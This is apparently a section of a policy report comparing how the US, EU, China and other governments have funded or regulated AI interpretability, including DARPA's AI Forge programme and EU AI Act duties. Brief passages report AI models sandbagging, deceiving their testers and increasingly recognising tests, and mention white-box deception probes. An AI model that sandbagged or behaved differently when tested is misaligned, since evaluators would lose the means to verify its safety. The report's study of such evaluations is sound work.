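Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2025) raised a different objection on 31 July. It accepted that the White House had identified some aspects of the black box problem, but complained that it had ignored how much worse the problem would get with artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. The interpretability passage does describe only today's systems. Ball would probably answer that this was deliberate. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the plan was a to-do list for the federal government, and that he saw no point in pretending to have answers to the long-term questions about AI. But research programmes take years, and the White House did not ask DARPA to plan for the possibility that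 a method that explains the models of 2025 will be of little use on the models that exist when the programme ends.

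## What has the US government done since naming it a priority?

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House made three recommendations on interpretability: a research programme led by DARPA, a place in the next national plan for AI research, and a hackathon for university talent. DARPA and NSF launched the research programme, AI Forge, on 1 June 2026, and the first round of applications had closed by August. In late 2026 there was still no public sign of a new national research plan or the hackathon.

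### From a workshop to a programme

DARPA began with a workshop in January 2026, where eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies agreed on a list of research problems. DARPA doesn't name the companies in its accounts of the workshop. It also mentions no university researchers among the participants, although universities were going to do the research.

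The list became DARPA's June report, which sets five challenges each for interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. Officials also drew on the Action Plan and conversations with the people who wrote it. They promised to update the report every six months, which partly addresses the worry that research on 2025 models will be out of date before it is finished.

In the request for information issued with the report, DARPA told each university to send one reply, approved by a senior official. The university had to rank the three subjects by interest and say whether it had ever signed a government subcontract within 30 days of winning one. DARPA received nearly 130 replies and took them as proof of an "urgent, nationwide demand" for the programme. They are weaker evidence than that, since a reply was at most eight pages long and might lead to a grant. The rankings would show how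 many universities put interpretability first, but DARPA's summary leaves them out.

NSF's part in AI Forge also differs a little from its earlier work on model internals. The official who spoke for it in NSF's announcement heads the directorate for technology, innovation and partnerships, which is responsible for making the country more competitive. He expected the intelligence community to supply the use cases.

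### Five challenges, one of them mechanistic

DARPA wants "operational interpretability", meaning explanations that people can use during a mission, with benchmarks to measure whether they help. For example, an AI agent scheduling fuel deliveries for an army unit might misread a message about a closed road on the second day and send a convoy to the wrong depot on the ninth. Four of DARPA's five interpretability challenges are relevant to this kind of failure.

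The challenge on causal methods is the closest to mechanistic interpretability. An engineer would look for the mechanism inside the model that made it misread the message, then predict which other messages would have the same effect. DARPA wants these claims to be testable, and wants to know how a mechanism behaves under stress and how a model's logic shifts during use. DARPA itself says the best existing work consists of academic proofs of concept, so this is a lot to ask of a one-year project. It suggests the same tools could also extract new concepts from models trained on scientific data, much as researchers had done with the chess program AlphaZero.

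In the challenge on long-running failures, investigators have no access to the model's internals. They would have a record of the messages, the agent's replies and the deliveries, and would have to trace the delivery to the wrong depot on day nine back to the message on day two. They could, for example, replay the record with that message changed. DARPA also wants tools that monitor a system continuously and keep records good enough to determine who or what was responsible for a failure. This work is more like an air accident investigation than the study of neural networks, but it is still useful because the armed forces may well be using a closed model whose internals they can't inspect.

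DARPA wants to automate explanation because experts currently do much of the analysis by hand, and it doesn't think this can keep up as models grow and spread. The software should tailor explanations to particular users, since the officer who has to reroute the convoy needs something different from the engineer who has to repair the agent. It should also handle images, audio and other sensor data. DARPA warns that automation could produce fluent but false explanations and lead people to trust the system too much, so it asks for continuous checks of the explanations. In 2016 it was open to software that would "rationalize" a system's behaviour, but it now regards a plausible story as a possible source of error.

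The challenge on agents concerns how the whole system forms goals, makes plans, uses tools and updates its memory. In the fuel example, the false report about the road stayed in the agent's memory for a week, and every later plan relied on it. A perfect account of the network's computation on day nine would show only that the model reasoned correctly from the false report. DARPA suggests "fingerprints" that identify common kinds of failure, and methods that trace odd behaviour to a particular part of the model's training. Only some of this work would need access to the model's internals.

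In the last challenge, which doesn't involve the convoy, DARPA wants ways to judge AI systems that do scientific research, including systems with more expertise than the people checking them. The difficult cases are tasks with no clear right answer, such as proposing a hypothesis from incomplete data or designing an experiment. DARPA expects AI judges to do part of the checking and wants tests of whether those judges are reliable. A team could develop these methods and tests without explaining how any model works.

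Only the causal challenge clearly requires the kind of research that Anthropic's interpretability team or David Bau's project does. DARPA's broad scope makes sense because an officer reviewing a failed mission needs more than a diagram of features. But it also means that DARPA could spend its whole interpretability budget without funding any mechanistic work.

### Why DARPA thinks companies won't do it

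DARPA argues that public money is needed because military users need things that ordinary customers don't. Their systems have to work where lives are at stake, act faster than people can supervise, connect securely to old equipment and meet strict certification standards. Solving these problems brings no immediate commercial payoff, it says, so companies leave them "underfunded and under-explored". The programme's manager, Matthew Marge (2026), said in an August conference talk, *Frontier AI for National Security*, "The market will not solve this organically."

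The argument is convincing for old equipment and certification, but less so for interpretability. A bank whose AI agent goes wrong after 200 steps also wants to know why, and would presumably pay to find out. Anthropic and other companies already fund research on model internals. DARPA is more convincing on the narrower claim that companies have little reason to produce evidence that would satisfy a military certifier, or to build tools for investigating a rival's closed model.

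DARPA says it doesn't want to duplicate commercial work. It hopes to make these problems less risky to work on until companies find them worth investing in, which assumes that a commercial payoff exists but is distant or uncertain. The Institute for Progress had made a similar case for public funding in March 2025.

The companies also helped choose the problems. They know better than anyone what they are neglecting, but they also gain when the government pays for research they all need. In Marge's diagram of the programme, they form a scientific advisory board and supply computing power and credits for their models. In return, they get early software, intellectual property and possible recruits.

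### Who can apply, and for how much

DARPA had said that a nonprofit would run the AI Forge forum, through which universities, companies and agencies manage the projects. Riverside Research issues the calls for proposals and negotiates the contracts, according to *About AI Forge*, a page from GovSignals, which operates the programme's online platform. A governing council, led by DARPA with NSF as co-lead, chooses the winners after a "Pitch Day" at which selected teams present their ideas. Each winner gets twelve months to do the research and then demonstrates the results to the council.

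The rules are strict in ways that matter for interpretability:

- Each university can submit one abstract per round, on one challenge. Northeastern, the home of the National Deep Inference Fabric, is on the list of participating institutions, and its interpretability researchers would have to compete internally with colleagues who work on control or robustness.
- Only American universities and military academies can lead a project. National laboratories can't take part at all, though companies can join a team if the administrator approves.
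- Lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents, and other foreign researchers need approval before the pitch stage.
- Teams should release their results under permissive open-source licences. This is good for the field, because any company or academic can then use a tool that the programme paid for.

A project in the first round of AI Forge could cost at most $1.5 million, including overheads. That is half the $3 million DARPA had mentioned in June, and less than the roughly $2 million a year each team received in its explainable AI programme. This comparison somewhat overstates the older programme's relative funding, because AI Forge pays for computing separately and sets no fixed limit on it.

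DARPA's launch documents for AI Forge give no total budget, and DARPA said only that it expected "several" awards a year. Ten projects at the $1.5 million cap would cost $15 million a year across all three subjects, excluding computing. In 2018, DARPA listed $17.4 million for explainable AI (XAI) alone. Unless DARPA makes many more than ten awards a year, the government is probably putting less money into interpretability through AI Forge than it put into XAI.

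Still, AI Forge now meets the test for a funded programme, which it did not on its first day, because universities have been able to apply for a stated sum. In August 2026 GovSignals counted 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* said the first round had closed and a schedule for the next would follow. Projects last a year, so even a team that won an award the next day would not finish before late August 2027.

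It is also unclear whether the programme solves the problem of access to closed models. DARPA promises researchers "frontier-scale compute and models", and applicants in the first round had to estimate the model credits they would need. Credits normally buy only the use of a commercial service, which is enough to study an agent's long-running failures from outside. A team studying causal mechanisms would need much deeper access from the companies, or would have to use open-weight models, as academics already do. Bau and his colleagues had proposed a standard for this deeper access in 2025, but the public rules for AI Forge contain nothing like it.

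### The second list of challenges

DARPA has already revised its list of challenges. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* describes a second cycle with nine challenges instead of fifteen. The number on interpretability has fallen from five to two, "Predict Emerging Failure" and "Establish Causal Accountability". The interpretability challenges are now about whether people can detect failures early enough to act, and then establish what caused them and how to correct them.

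The evaluation of AI-made science has moved to a new fourth subject, AI assurance, where it fits better. Automated explanation and agent tracing are no longer separate challenges, although the other two may still cover them. "Causal accountability" appears to merge the original causal challenge with the one on long-running failures. If so, it combines the most mechanistic challenge on the old list with the one that ruled out any access to internals, and applicants could take either approach.

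The new list is easier to defend as a definition of interpretability, because an operator wants a warning, a cause and a remedy. But it doesn't commit DARPA to research on models' internals any more firmly than the old list did.

GovSignals promised the next schedule for 23 October, so the second list was apparently out by then, less than five months after the first. No project could have finished in that time. The changes must therefore reflect second thoughts among officials and companies, or developments in AI generally, rather than anything learned from the programme's own research.

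CAISI, the third agency in the partnership, has changed its name again. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists much the same duties as before, with "SI" in place of "AI". Interpretability is still not among them, so the agency's commitment to it is mainly its part in AI Forge.

### The research plan and the August strategy

The recommendation about the National AI R&D Strategic Plan was the easiest of the three to carry out, since the White House only had to publish a document it was already preparing. Advocates expected a new edition in 2025. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a Federation of American Scientists proposal from before the Action Plan, urged officials to include AI assurance and security in "the 2025 update". No new edition seems to have appeared by late 2026, so the Biden administration's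 May 2023 plan would still be the latest.

The lack of a new edition of the research plan may matter more than the delay to AI Forge. The proposal in the other Federation of American Scientists memo relied on the research plan to justify new funding in several agencies. Without a new edition, an official at the energy department, for example, can't cite the plan when asking for interpretability funding. The official could still cite the Action Plan, but it assigns the research to DARPA.

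In August 2026, the White House published a related document, *The National Security Science and Technology Strategy*, which names 15 critical technology areas in which the United States intends to lead. According to the technology news site The Next Web (*White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list*, 2026), one of these areas is AI and autonomy, and its 12 subfields include "interpretability and control". Adversarial robustness appears in another entry, so all three of the Action Plan's subjects are on the list. The appendix containing these entries updates the government's official list of critical and emerging technologies.

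That makes interpretability a stated priority again, though a weak one. It shares an entry with control, on a list that also includes swarm intelligence and robotics. The government also says that the subfields only illustrate the scope of each area. A laboratory could cite the entry in a grant application, but the entry alone does not assign research to any agency.

The science office and the National Security Council are to follow up with more detailed strategies for the listed technologies. A strategy for AI could do some of what the missing research plan was meant to do, at least for defence. It would be less suited to the university research that NSF funds for civilian purposes.

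The Next Web focused more on the strategy's omission of open-weight AI, which the White House had encouraged in the Action Plan a year earlier. Academic interpretability research would suffer if the government lost interest in such models. But the strategy's lists are only illustrative, so the omission is weak evidence of a change in policy.

### The hackathon, and an audit of the whole plan

The Action Plan did not put anyone in charge of the hackathon, and no public evidence shows that it took place. A defence or intelligence agency might have held a closed event without announcing it. AI Forge's Pitch Day also brings university researchers before defence officials, but they go there to ask for funding, not to test AI systems.

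Interpretability is somewhat behind the rest of the plan. *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, assessed all 103 of the plan's recommendations as of 27 August 2026. It found that the government had completed 7, partly implemented 54 and begun work on another 9. It could not verify progress on the remaining 33 from public sources. About two-thirds of the recommendations had therefore progressed, compared with one of the three on interpretability.

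Three is a very small sample, and something "not verifiable" may still have been done. The Wilson Center's published article also doesn't discuss interpretability, AI Forge, the research plan or the hackathon, so the count of one in three is a judgment based on other evidence. The omission is a little surprising because AI Forge was almost three months old by then. The article's discussion of AI models focuses on CAISI's evaluations, including those of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. This focus fairly reflects where the government's visible effort has gone.

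The Wilson Center found the most progress on recommendations that a department could satisfy by issuing a document or setting up a process, and the least on those that required construction, new appropriations or sustained coordination. AI Forge fits this pattern, since DARPA has produced a report, a forum and a call for proposals but has yet to show any research. The hackathon, which needed several agencies to coordinate, fits too. The research plan is the exception, because the White House could have completed that recommendation by publishing a document and apparently hasn't.

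### What Congress has contributed

AI Forge is based on the Action Plan. In their launch documents, DARPA and NSF cite no defence authorization act or other law that requires them to study interpretability or reserves money for it. DARPA can run the programme under its general powers, but a future administration could drop it without Congress having to repeal a law.

Congress contributed indirectly to the August strategy. The CHIPS and Science Act requires the White House science office to produce a science and innovation strategy after each National Security Strategy, but the executive branch chose interpretability as a subfield.

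The White House has not made interpretability a prominent request to Congress either. According to the Wilson Center's summary of its March 2026 framework for AI legislation, the administration asked for laws to protect children, deal with the local effects of data centres, prevent censorship, train workers and override some state AI rules. The summary does not include research on how models work. The Next Web reported that the Pentagon's latest budget request included $4.2 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure", which Congress had not approved. Ten AI Forge projects at the first-round cap would cost less than 0.5 per cent of that.

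The Wilson Center wants Congress to provide lasting authority and money where executive action falls short, and to require regular public reports on all 103 recommendations. Those reports would show whether the hackathon took place.

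## What have the EU, China and other governments said?

The American government wants to pay for interpretability research. The European Union has instead passed a law requiring companies that sell certain AI systems to make sure customers can interpret the output, though this requirement has not yet taken effect. China has done some of both since 2017. In the main EU and Chinese policy documents, "interpretability" or "explainability" rarely means mechanistic interpretability, and the most specific European text on model internals doesn't use the word.

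### Output that a bank can interpret

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems. These include AI for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as sorting job applications or scoring people for credit, and AI that performs a safety function in products that other EU laws regulate. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it.

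If a software company sells a bank a credit-scoring system, the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 13* requires the company to make the system transparent enough for the bank to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The company must also supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known conditions that affect that accuracy, and the measures that let people oversee it. It must describe the system's ability to help explain its own output only "where applicable", so a company whose system has no such ability may be able to omit this.

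To interpret a score, the bank needs to know how likely a person with that score is to default, whether the system is unreliable for people who have recently moved to the country, and when a loan officer should check the result. The software company can find out all of this by running the system on past loans. Article 13 does not mention the neural network's parameters or internal activity, and the bank would have little use for them.

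Other parts of the Act go slightly further. Recital 72, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's website, says deployers should be able to understand how a high-risk system works. But a recital doesn't create a duty by itself, and a general description might satisfy this one. Article 14, on human oversight, refers to "interpretation tools and methods" that may help a person interpret the output, but doesn't name any. A saliency map would presumably qualify.

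Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) write in *Transparent AI* that the Act obliges providers to make their systems interpretable to users and affected people. They define interpretability as understanding how a model functions internally. Under that definition their claim is wrong, because Article 13 requires only that deployers be able to interpret a system's output. They are more justified in complaining that few regulations define a "sufficient" explanation or specify how to evaluate one.

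### An explanation for the applicant

A loan applicant whom the bank refuses has a separate right, under the European Commission's *Article 86*, to ask the bank for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the applicant considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

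The right applies only where no other EU law provides it, so it partly depends on the unsettled dispute over the GDPR. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, published an opinion piece arguing that Article 86 may have limited practical effect for this reason. But Article 86 does close one gap in the GDPR. It covers any decision that a deployer takes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, so a bank can't avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal.

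The bank owes this explanation even though it may never have had access to the model's parameters. It could tell the applicant that the system gave them a low score, that their debts were high for their income, and that a loan officer followed the score. To check whether the debts affected the score, it could resubmit the application with smaller debts and see whether the score rose. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation must let people effectively challenge a decision. A truthful list of the main factors would often be enough to let them do so.

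It is unclear whether Article 86 requires explanations to be truthful. Unlike NIST's 2021 principles, it doesn't make accuracy a separate condition, although a court might decide that a false explanation is not "meaningful". If it did, someone would have to check explanations against the system. For a credit model that uses a few dozen numbers, varying the inputs would usually be enough. That test would be much less convincing for a large language model that had read the applicant's bank statements and written an assessment, so courts could eventually demand white-box evidence even though legislators didn't ask for it.

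### The postponement

The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amendment that took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Under the new timetable, given in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*, the duties in Article 13 apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

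The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the bodies that will check compliance. It doesn't cite any difficulty in making AI interpretable. But companies were relying on the missing standards to know how to comply, and it is hard to write a standard for "sufficiently transparent".

Many systems will be exempt for longer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that an Annex III system already on the market before December 2027 has to meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not they are modified. A bank that installs credit-scoring software in mid-2027 could therefore use it for years without the software company having to satisfy Article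 13.

The date for Article 86 is less clear, but a refused applicant probably can't use it until December 2027. The article is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, the right it grants exists only for high-risk systems, and the rules the EU postponed include those that classify a system as high-risk.

### The Code of Practice and access to internals

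The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that developers of these models can use to show that they comply. Its chapter on safety and security is relevant only to companies with the most advanced models. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that there would be about 5 to 15 such companies.

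The words "interpretability" and "white-box" do not appear in the safety chapter, which the institute reproduces in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Even so, it deals with model internals more directly than Articles 13 and 86 do. A company that signs must give the people who evaluate its model adequate access, including, "as appropriate", to three kinds of internal information:

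- Activations are the model's internal activity while it processes an input.
- Gradients show how small changes inside the model, or in its input, would alter the result.
- Logits are the raw scores from which the model chooses its next word.

An evaluation team with access to a model's activations could run deception probes like those UK AISI tried on its sandbagging models. The commitment also covers independent external evaluators, which matters more than covering the company's own staff, who can usually get such access anyway.

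However, the company has several ways to refuse. It can argue that questions and answers are enough to test a model's knowledge of biological weapons, and it must consider whether deeper access would make the model easier to steal. It can do without outside evaluators if its model is no more dangerous than one that has already passed an assessment, or if it searches for qualified people and finds none. But it must report to the Commission's AI Office what access each group of evaluators had, which gives officials a basis for objecting.

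The Code's example evaluation methods include benchmarks, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous. None of the listed methods requires examining a model's internals. The Code separately lists "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" as a possible source of risk, which companies have to consider but don't have to research.

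The most promising route to interpretability in the Code is through its evaluation rules. Companies must use state-of-the-art evaluations and minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, for instance by sandbagging. If white-box methods became the best way to detect sandbagging, companies would have to adopt them without any change to the text. UK AISI's sandbagging experiment showed that these methods are not yet the best way.

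Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argued in May that outside evaluators need white-box access now, meaning the ability to see and alter a model's internal activity. It said that models increasingly recognise tests, so evaluators without this access may soon be unable to verify safety claims about loss of control, which could undermine the aims of the AI Act and the Code. Apollo would benefit from such access, but UK AISI's December findings on test awareness support its premise.

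Article 92 of the Act also allows the Commission itself to evaluate a general-purpose model and to request access through technical means that include source code. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, enforcement powers such as demanding access or recalling a model began on 2 August 2026, though companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

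UK AISI has no comparable power over companies. But the experts who led drafting of the safety chapter doubted that the AI Office had enough specialists to do its job. They wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and pointed to UK AISI as the example of how a government can recruit them.

### European research funding

The EU has funded explainable AI for years, separately from its regulation. In 2019 the European Research Council, which supports individual scientists, began funding a project called XAI, led by the Italian computer scientist Fosca Giannotti, with a grant of about €2.5 million. The project aimed to explain the decisions of black-box systems, which made it closer to DARPA's much larger programme of the same name than to mechanistic research.

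Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, included a call for proposals on "Explainable and Robust AI" in its plans for 2024. The call was funded and covered generative models. It paired explainability with robustness, much as the White House did a year later. A team could have proposed to study a model's internals, but the Commission did not single out that work.

### One Chinese term, two English ones

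Chinese policy documents normally use a single term, 可解释性 (kějiěshìxìng), which literally means the quality of being explainable. Translators translate it as "explainability" in some documents and "interpretability" in others, so a different word in English does not necessarily mean that the policy has changed. Researchers can specify mechanistic interpretability by adding 机制 (jīzhì, "mechanism") in front of the term.

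China's cabinet, the State Council, made explainability a stated priority in its New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017, nine months after the White House did the same in its first research plan. In a list of basic theories to develop, the State Council called for advances in machine learning that would produce AI with high explainability and a strong ability to generalise, meaning to cope with cases unlike its training data. This was a small part of a very long plan, and the State Council didn't say whether researchers should explain existing networks or invent better ones.

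By 2022, the National Natural Science Foundation of China, which funds basic research, was inviting proposals for a programme on "explainable and generalisable next-generation AI methods". It asked for three kinds of work. The first was mathematical research into why deep learning works, including how well networks can approximate a function and why they perform well on new data. The second was combining learning with explicit rules to build models that are easier to explain and need less labelled data. The third was applications in the sciences.

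The mathematical part concerns the inside of neural networks, but its aim is to find laws that hold for networks in general rather than the mechanisms of one trained model. The work on rules resembles the "interpretable models" strategy in DARPA's 2016 call. So the programme counts as public funding for explainable AI, but only loosely as funding for mechanistic interpretability.

This is weak evidence of what Chinese scientists study. Bau and his colleagues attributed China's lead in interpretability to its open models rather than a government programme.

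China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, imposes duties similar to Europe's. A person can demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on them, and can refuse a decision made by a machine alone. The right to an explanation appears in the main text of the law, which leaves less room for legal dispute than there was in Europe. As in Europe, a company can try to meet this duty by giving a list of factors.

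### China's safety framework

China's AI Safety Governance Framework addresses model internals more directly. According to DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), a national technical committee on cybersecurity standards (TC260) released the first version on 9 September 2024. The framework lists explainability first among the risks under models and algorithms. The committee said that deep learning systems have complex internal workings, which make their outputs hard to predict and their errors hard to trace.

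As a remedy, the committee wanted developers to explain clearly a system's internal structure, reasoning logic and results, in a way that accurately reflected how the system produced its output. This standard is more demanding than Article 86, at least as written. The committee also called for research on explainability, covering machine learning theory, training methods and the way people interact with AI. Tracing a model's internal computations would clearly fall within what the committee asked for, although it did not name mechanistic interpretability or any of its techniques.

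How far this framework represents the government is debatable. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Science and Technology Daily, 2025), an article in a state newspaper, says the Chinese government drafted the 2025 revision with research organisations and leading companies. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) treats it as a guide to what technical experts and policy advisers think, published by China's most influential AI standards body. The framework is neither a law nor a funding programme. It probably counts as a stated priority, though a weaker one than a State Council plan.

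The second version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework came out on 15 September 2025. It grades risks by severity and, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, adds technical recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life. Sheehan and Singer found growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about people losing control of AI. The second version builds on the 2024 one, whose broad language on explainability remains the best guide to what TC260 means by the word.

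### When scientists write for governments

The documents that involved the most governments are also the least official. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, countries agreed to support a report on the state of AI safety science. The British government commissioned it, UK AISI provided the secretariat, and Yoshua Bengio chaired it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and full reports titled *International AI Safety Report* followed in January 2025 and February 2026. About 30 countries, including China and the United States, nominated experts to advise on the first two.

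The 2025 International AI Safety Report said that developers still understand little about how their general-purpose models operate, which makes faults harder to predict and fix. It said interpretability techniques could help but described the research as nascent, the word the British government had used in 2023. The 2026 edition stressed that models had become better at telling a test from real use.

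These are the views of the scientists who wrote the report and had full control of its content. Nominating an adviser did not make the report a country's policy. The report was also meant to summarise evidence, not to recommend what governments should fund, so a minister could accept everything in it about interpretability and still spend nothing on the research.

The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in May 2025, came from a meeting that Singapore's government hosted in April. The more than 100 participants came from 11 countries and included researchers from leading American companies and Chinese universities. The document divides the field into three areas, which are assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. Interpretability appears within these areas as one of many ways to check or monitor a system, rather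 than as an area of its own.

The meeting showed that American and Chinese researchers could agree on such a list two months before the White House published its own. But the participants took part as individuals. Singapore's government let them use its name and provided the venue, and no government promised to fund the research.

### South Korea and India

Among other governments, South Korea has gone furthest in law. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and covers "high-impact" systems, which are similar to the EU's high-risk category. Companies must have a plan for explaining such a system's results, the main criteria behind them and the data used in training, as far as technically feasible. The qualification is sensible because no one can explain much about a large neural network, but it may also let companies explain less when their systems are harder to understand.

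India has funded some research. In October 2024 the government's IndiaAI Mission selected eight projects on responsible AI, one of them on explainable AI (XAI) for security. This was small-scale support for XAI in the older sense.

| Government | Document | Date | Sense of the word | Level of recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | New Generation AI Development Plan | July 2017 | More explainable machine learning | Stated priority |
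| China | Personal Information Protection Law | November 2021 | Reasons for the person affected | Legal requirement |
| China | Science foundation's programme on explainable AI | By 2022 | Theory of deep learning, and models that are easier to explain | Funded programme |
| EU | Horizon Europe call on explainable and robust AI | 2024 | Explainable AI, including generative models | Funded programme |
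| EU | AI Act, Article 13 | Applies from December 2027 | Output that deployers can interpret | Legal requirement, postponed |
| EU | AI Act, Article 86 | August 2026 on paper, probably December 2027 in practice | Reasons for the person affected | Legal requirement |
| China | AI Safety Governance Framework | September 2024, revised September 2025 | Internal structure, reasoning and results | Stated priority, from a standards body |
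| India | IndiaAI Mission projects | October 2024 | Explainable AI | Funded project |
| EU | Code of Practice, safety chapter | July 2025 | Access to internals, without the word "interpretability" | Voluntary commitment |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | January 2026 | Reasons for a system's results | Legal requirement |
| About 30 countries, as nominators | *International AI Safety Report* | 2024 to 2026 | Understanding of model internals | Mention, by scientists |
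| Singapore, as host | Singapore Consensus | May 2025 | A way to check and monitor systems | Mention, by scientists |

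## How far behind industry were governments, compared with explainable AI?

Governments were between two and four and a half years behind companies on mechanistic interpretability, and about three years ahead of them on explainable AI (XAI), measured from the most obvious dates. The lag is the date of a government milestone minus the date of an industry milestone, so a negative number means that the government moved first. The result depends a good deal on which dates are used.

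### When companies took up mechanistic interpretability

A field reaches the industry milestone when companies have permanent teams and budgets for it and publish on it regularly. Three dates are plausible for mechanistic interpretability.

The earliest is 10 March 2020, when *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) opened a series of articles on circuits, which are groups of connected features that carry out part of a network's computation. All six researchers worked at OpenAI, where the paper came from the Clarity team. They studied an image classifier, InceptionV1, and argued that a person could read meaningful algorithms off its parameters. One of their main examples was a family of neurons that respond to curves. They worked out how the network builds these from simpler line detectors, then used that understanding to set the parameters by hand, and the handmade version behaved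 much like the original. They called their general claims speculative and admitted that some neurons respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The second date is 22 December 2021, when *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) began Anthropic's research series, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Olah had left OpenAI to help found Anthropic. According to Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, the founders made interpretability central to the company and focused it on language models. This is the best of the three dates because Anthropic kept the team and the series going, and because governments later worried about language models.

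The latest date comes from Google DeepMind. In February 2023 the interview podcast AXRP (2023) introduced Neel Nanda, who had worked on the Anthropic paper, as about to join DeepMind's language model interpretability team, so the team existed by then and may be older. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) lists mechanistic interpretability among the safety team's three "big bets" of the previous year and a half, which also points to early 2023. Someone who doesn't count one company's enthusiasm as "industry" would choose this date.

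The three dates are not fully independent, because Olah helped write the first paper in both series and Nanda went from the second company to the third. In April 2024, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) estimated that the whole field of mechanistic interpretability had perhaps 50 full-time positions. Anthropic's team had 17 people and had hired ten during 2023. DARPA's XAI programme had funded a dozen teams, including one at Oregon State University with eight computer scientists. XAI may well have involved more people than mechanistic interpretability did three years after the programme ended.

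### When companies started to offer explanations

The clearest industry dates for explainable AI are product launches. On 19 September 2018, IBM (2018) announced a cloud service that detected bias and explained an AI system's decisions as the system made them. The service worked with AI systems from several suppliers.

IBM followed this on 8 August 2019 with AI Explainability 360, a free collection of explanation methods for programmers (Computerworld, 2019). Google's cloud business launched its version on 21 November. In *Increasing transparency with Google Cloud Explainable AI*, Frey (2019) explained that it scored how much each factor in the data contributed to a model's output. She warned that the scores reflect patterns the model has found and don't reveal fundamental relationships in the data or the population behind it.

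August 2019 is a reasonable main date because it falls between the other two. 2018 is also reasonable, since the service from that year already explained individual decisions to business customers.

### The calculation

To calculate a lag in months, multiply the difference in years by 12 and add the difference in months. The following sums start from Anthropic's paper of December 2021:

- The British discussion paper of October 2023 gives 2 × 12 + (10 − 12) = 22 months.
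- The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 gives 4 × 12 + (7 − 12) = 43 months.
- AI Forge, launched in June 2026, gives 5 × 12 + (6 − 12) = 54 months.

For XAI, the government date is August 2016, when DARPA called for proposals, and the industry date is August 2019. Government was therefore three years ahead of industry, which is a lag of −36 months.

The table repeats the calculation with the other dates. All lags are in months.

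| Government milestone | Earliest industry date | Main industry date | Latest industry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability, counted from: | March 2020 | December 2021 | February 2023 |
| NSF's call for safety research, February 2023 | 35 | 14 | 0 |
| British discussion paper, October 2023 | 43 | 22 | 8 |
| NSF's grant to Northeastern, May 2024 | 50 | 29 | 15 |
| UK AISI's stated priority, March 2025 | 60 | 39 | 25 |
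| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | 64 | 43 | 29 |
| AI Forge, June 2026 | 75 | 54 | 40 |
| XAI, counted from: | September 2018 | August 2019 | November 2019 |
| EU adopts the GDPR, April 2016 | −29 | −40 | −43 |
| DARPA's XAI call, August 2016 | −25 | −36 | −39 |
| DARPA's XAI programme starts, May 2017 | −16 | −27 | −30 |

The government's lag is measured up to the launch of AI Forge, which slightly understates the delay. Measuring to the first call for proposals could add up to two months.

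### How much depends on the dates

No government was ahead of industry on mechanistic interpretability, whichever industry date in the table is used. The closest case is NSF's 2023 call, which came out about three weeks after the podcast that mentions DeepMind's team. But none of the call's first awards visibly went to interpretability, so NSF's grant to Northeastern better marks the start of public funding. That grant puts the American government 15 to 50 months behind industry, depending on which industry date is used.

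The answer can depend more on how interpretability research is defined than on which dates are compared. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) counts earlier and parallel work on language and vision as mechanistic interpretability, as well as the research around the two circuits series. Sharkey and colleagues likewise treat the older methods and the mechanistic ones as overlapping strands of one field. If this view is right, DARPA's 2016 call was an early investment in the same research, and governments were never late. The call came 43 months before OpenAI's first circuits article and 64 months before Anthropic's.

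The continuity argument is partly right, since part of DARPA's programme did look inside neural networks, but most of the programme had other aims. Accepting the argument also means dating industry's start earlier. Amodei dates the early era of mechanistic interpretability from 2014 and says that Olah first worked on it at Google. By his dating, companies were studying individual neurons about two years before DARPA asked for proposals.

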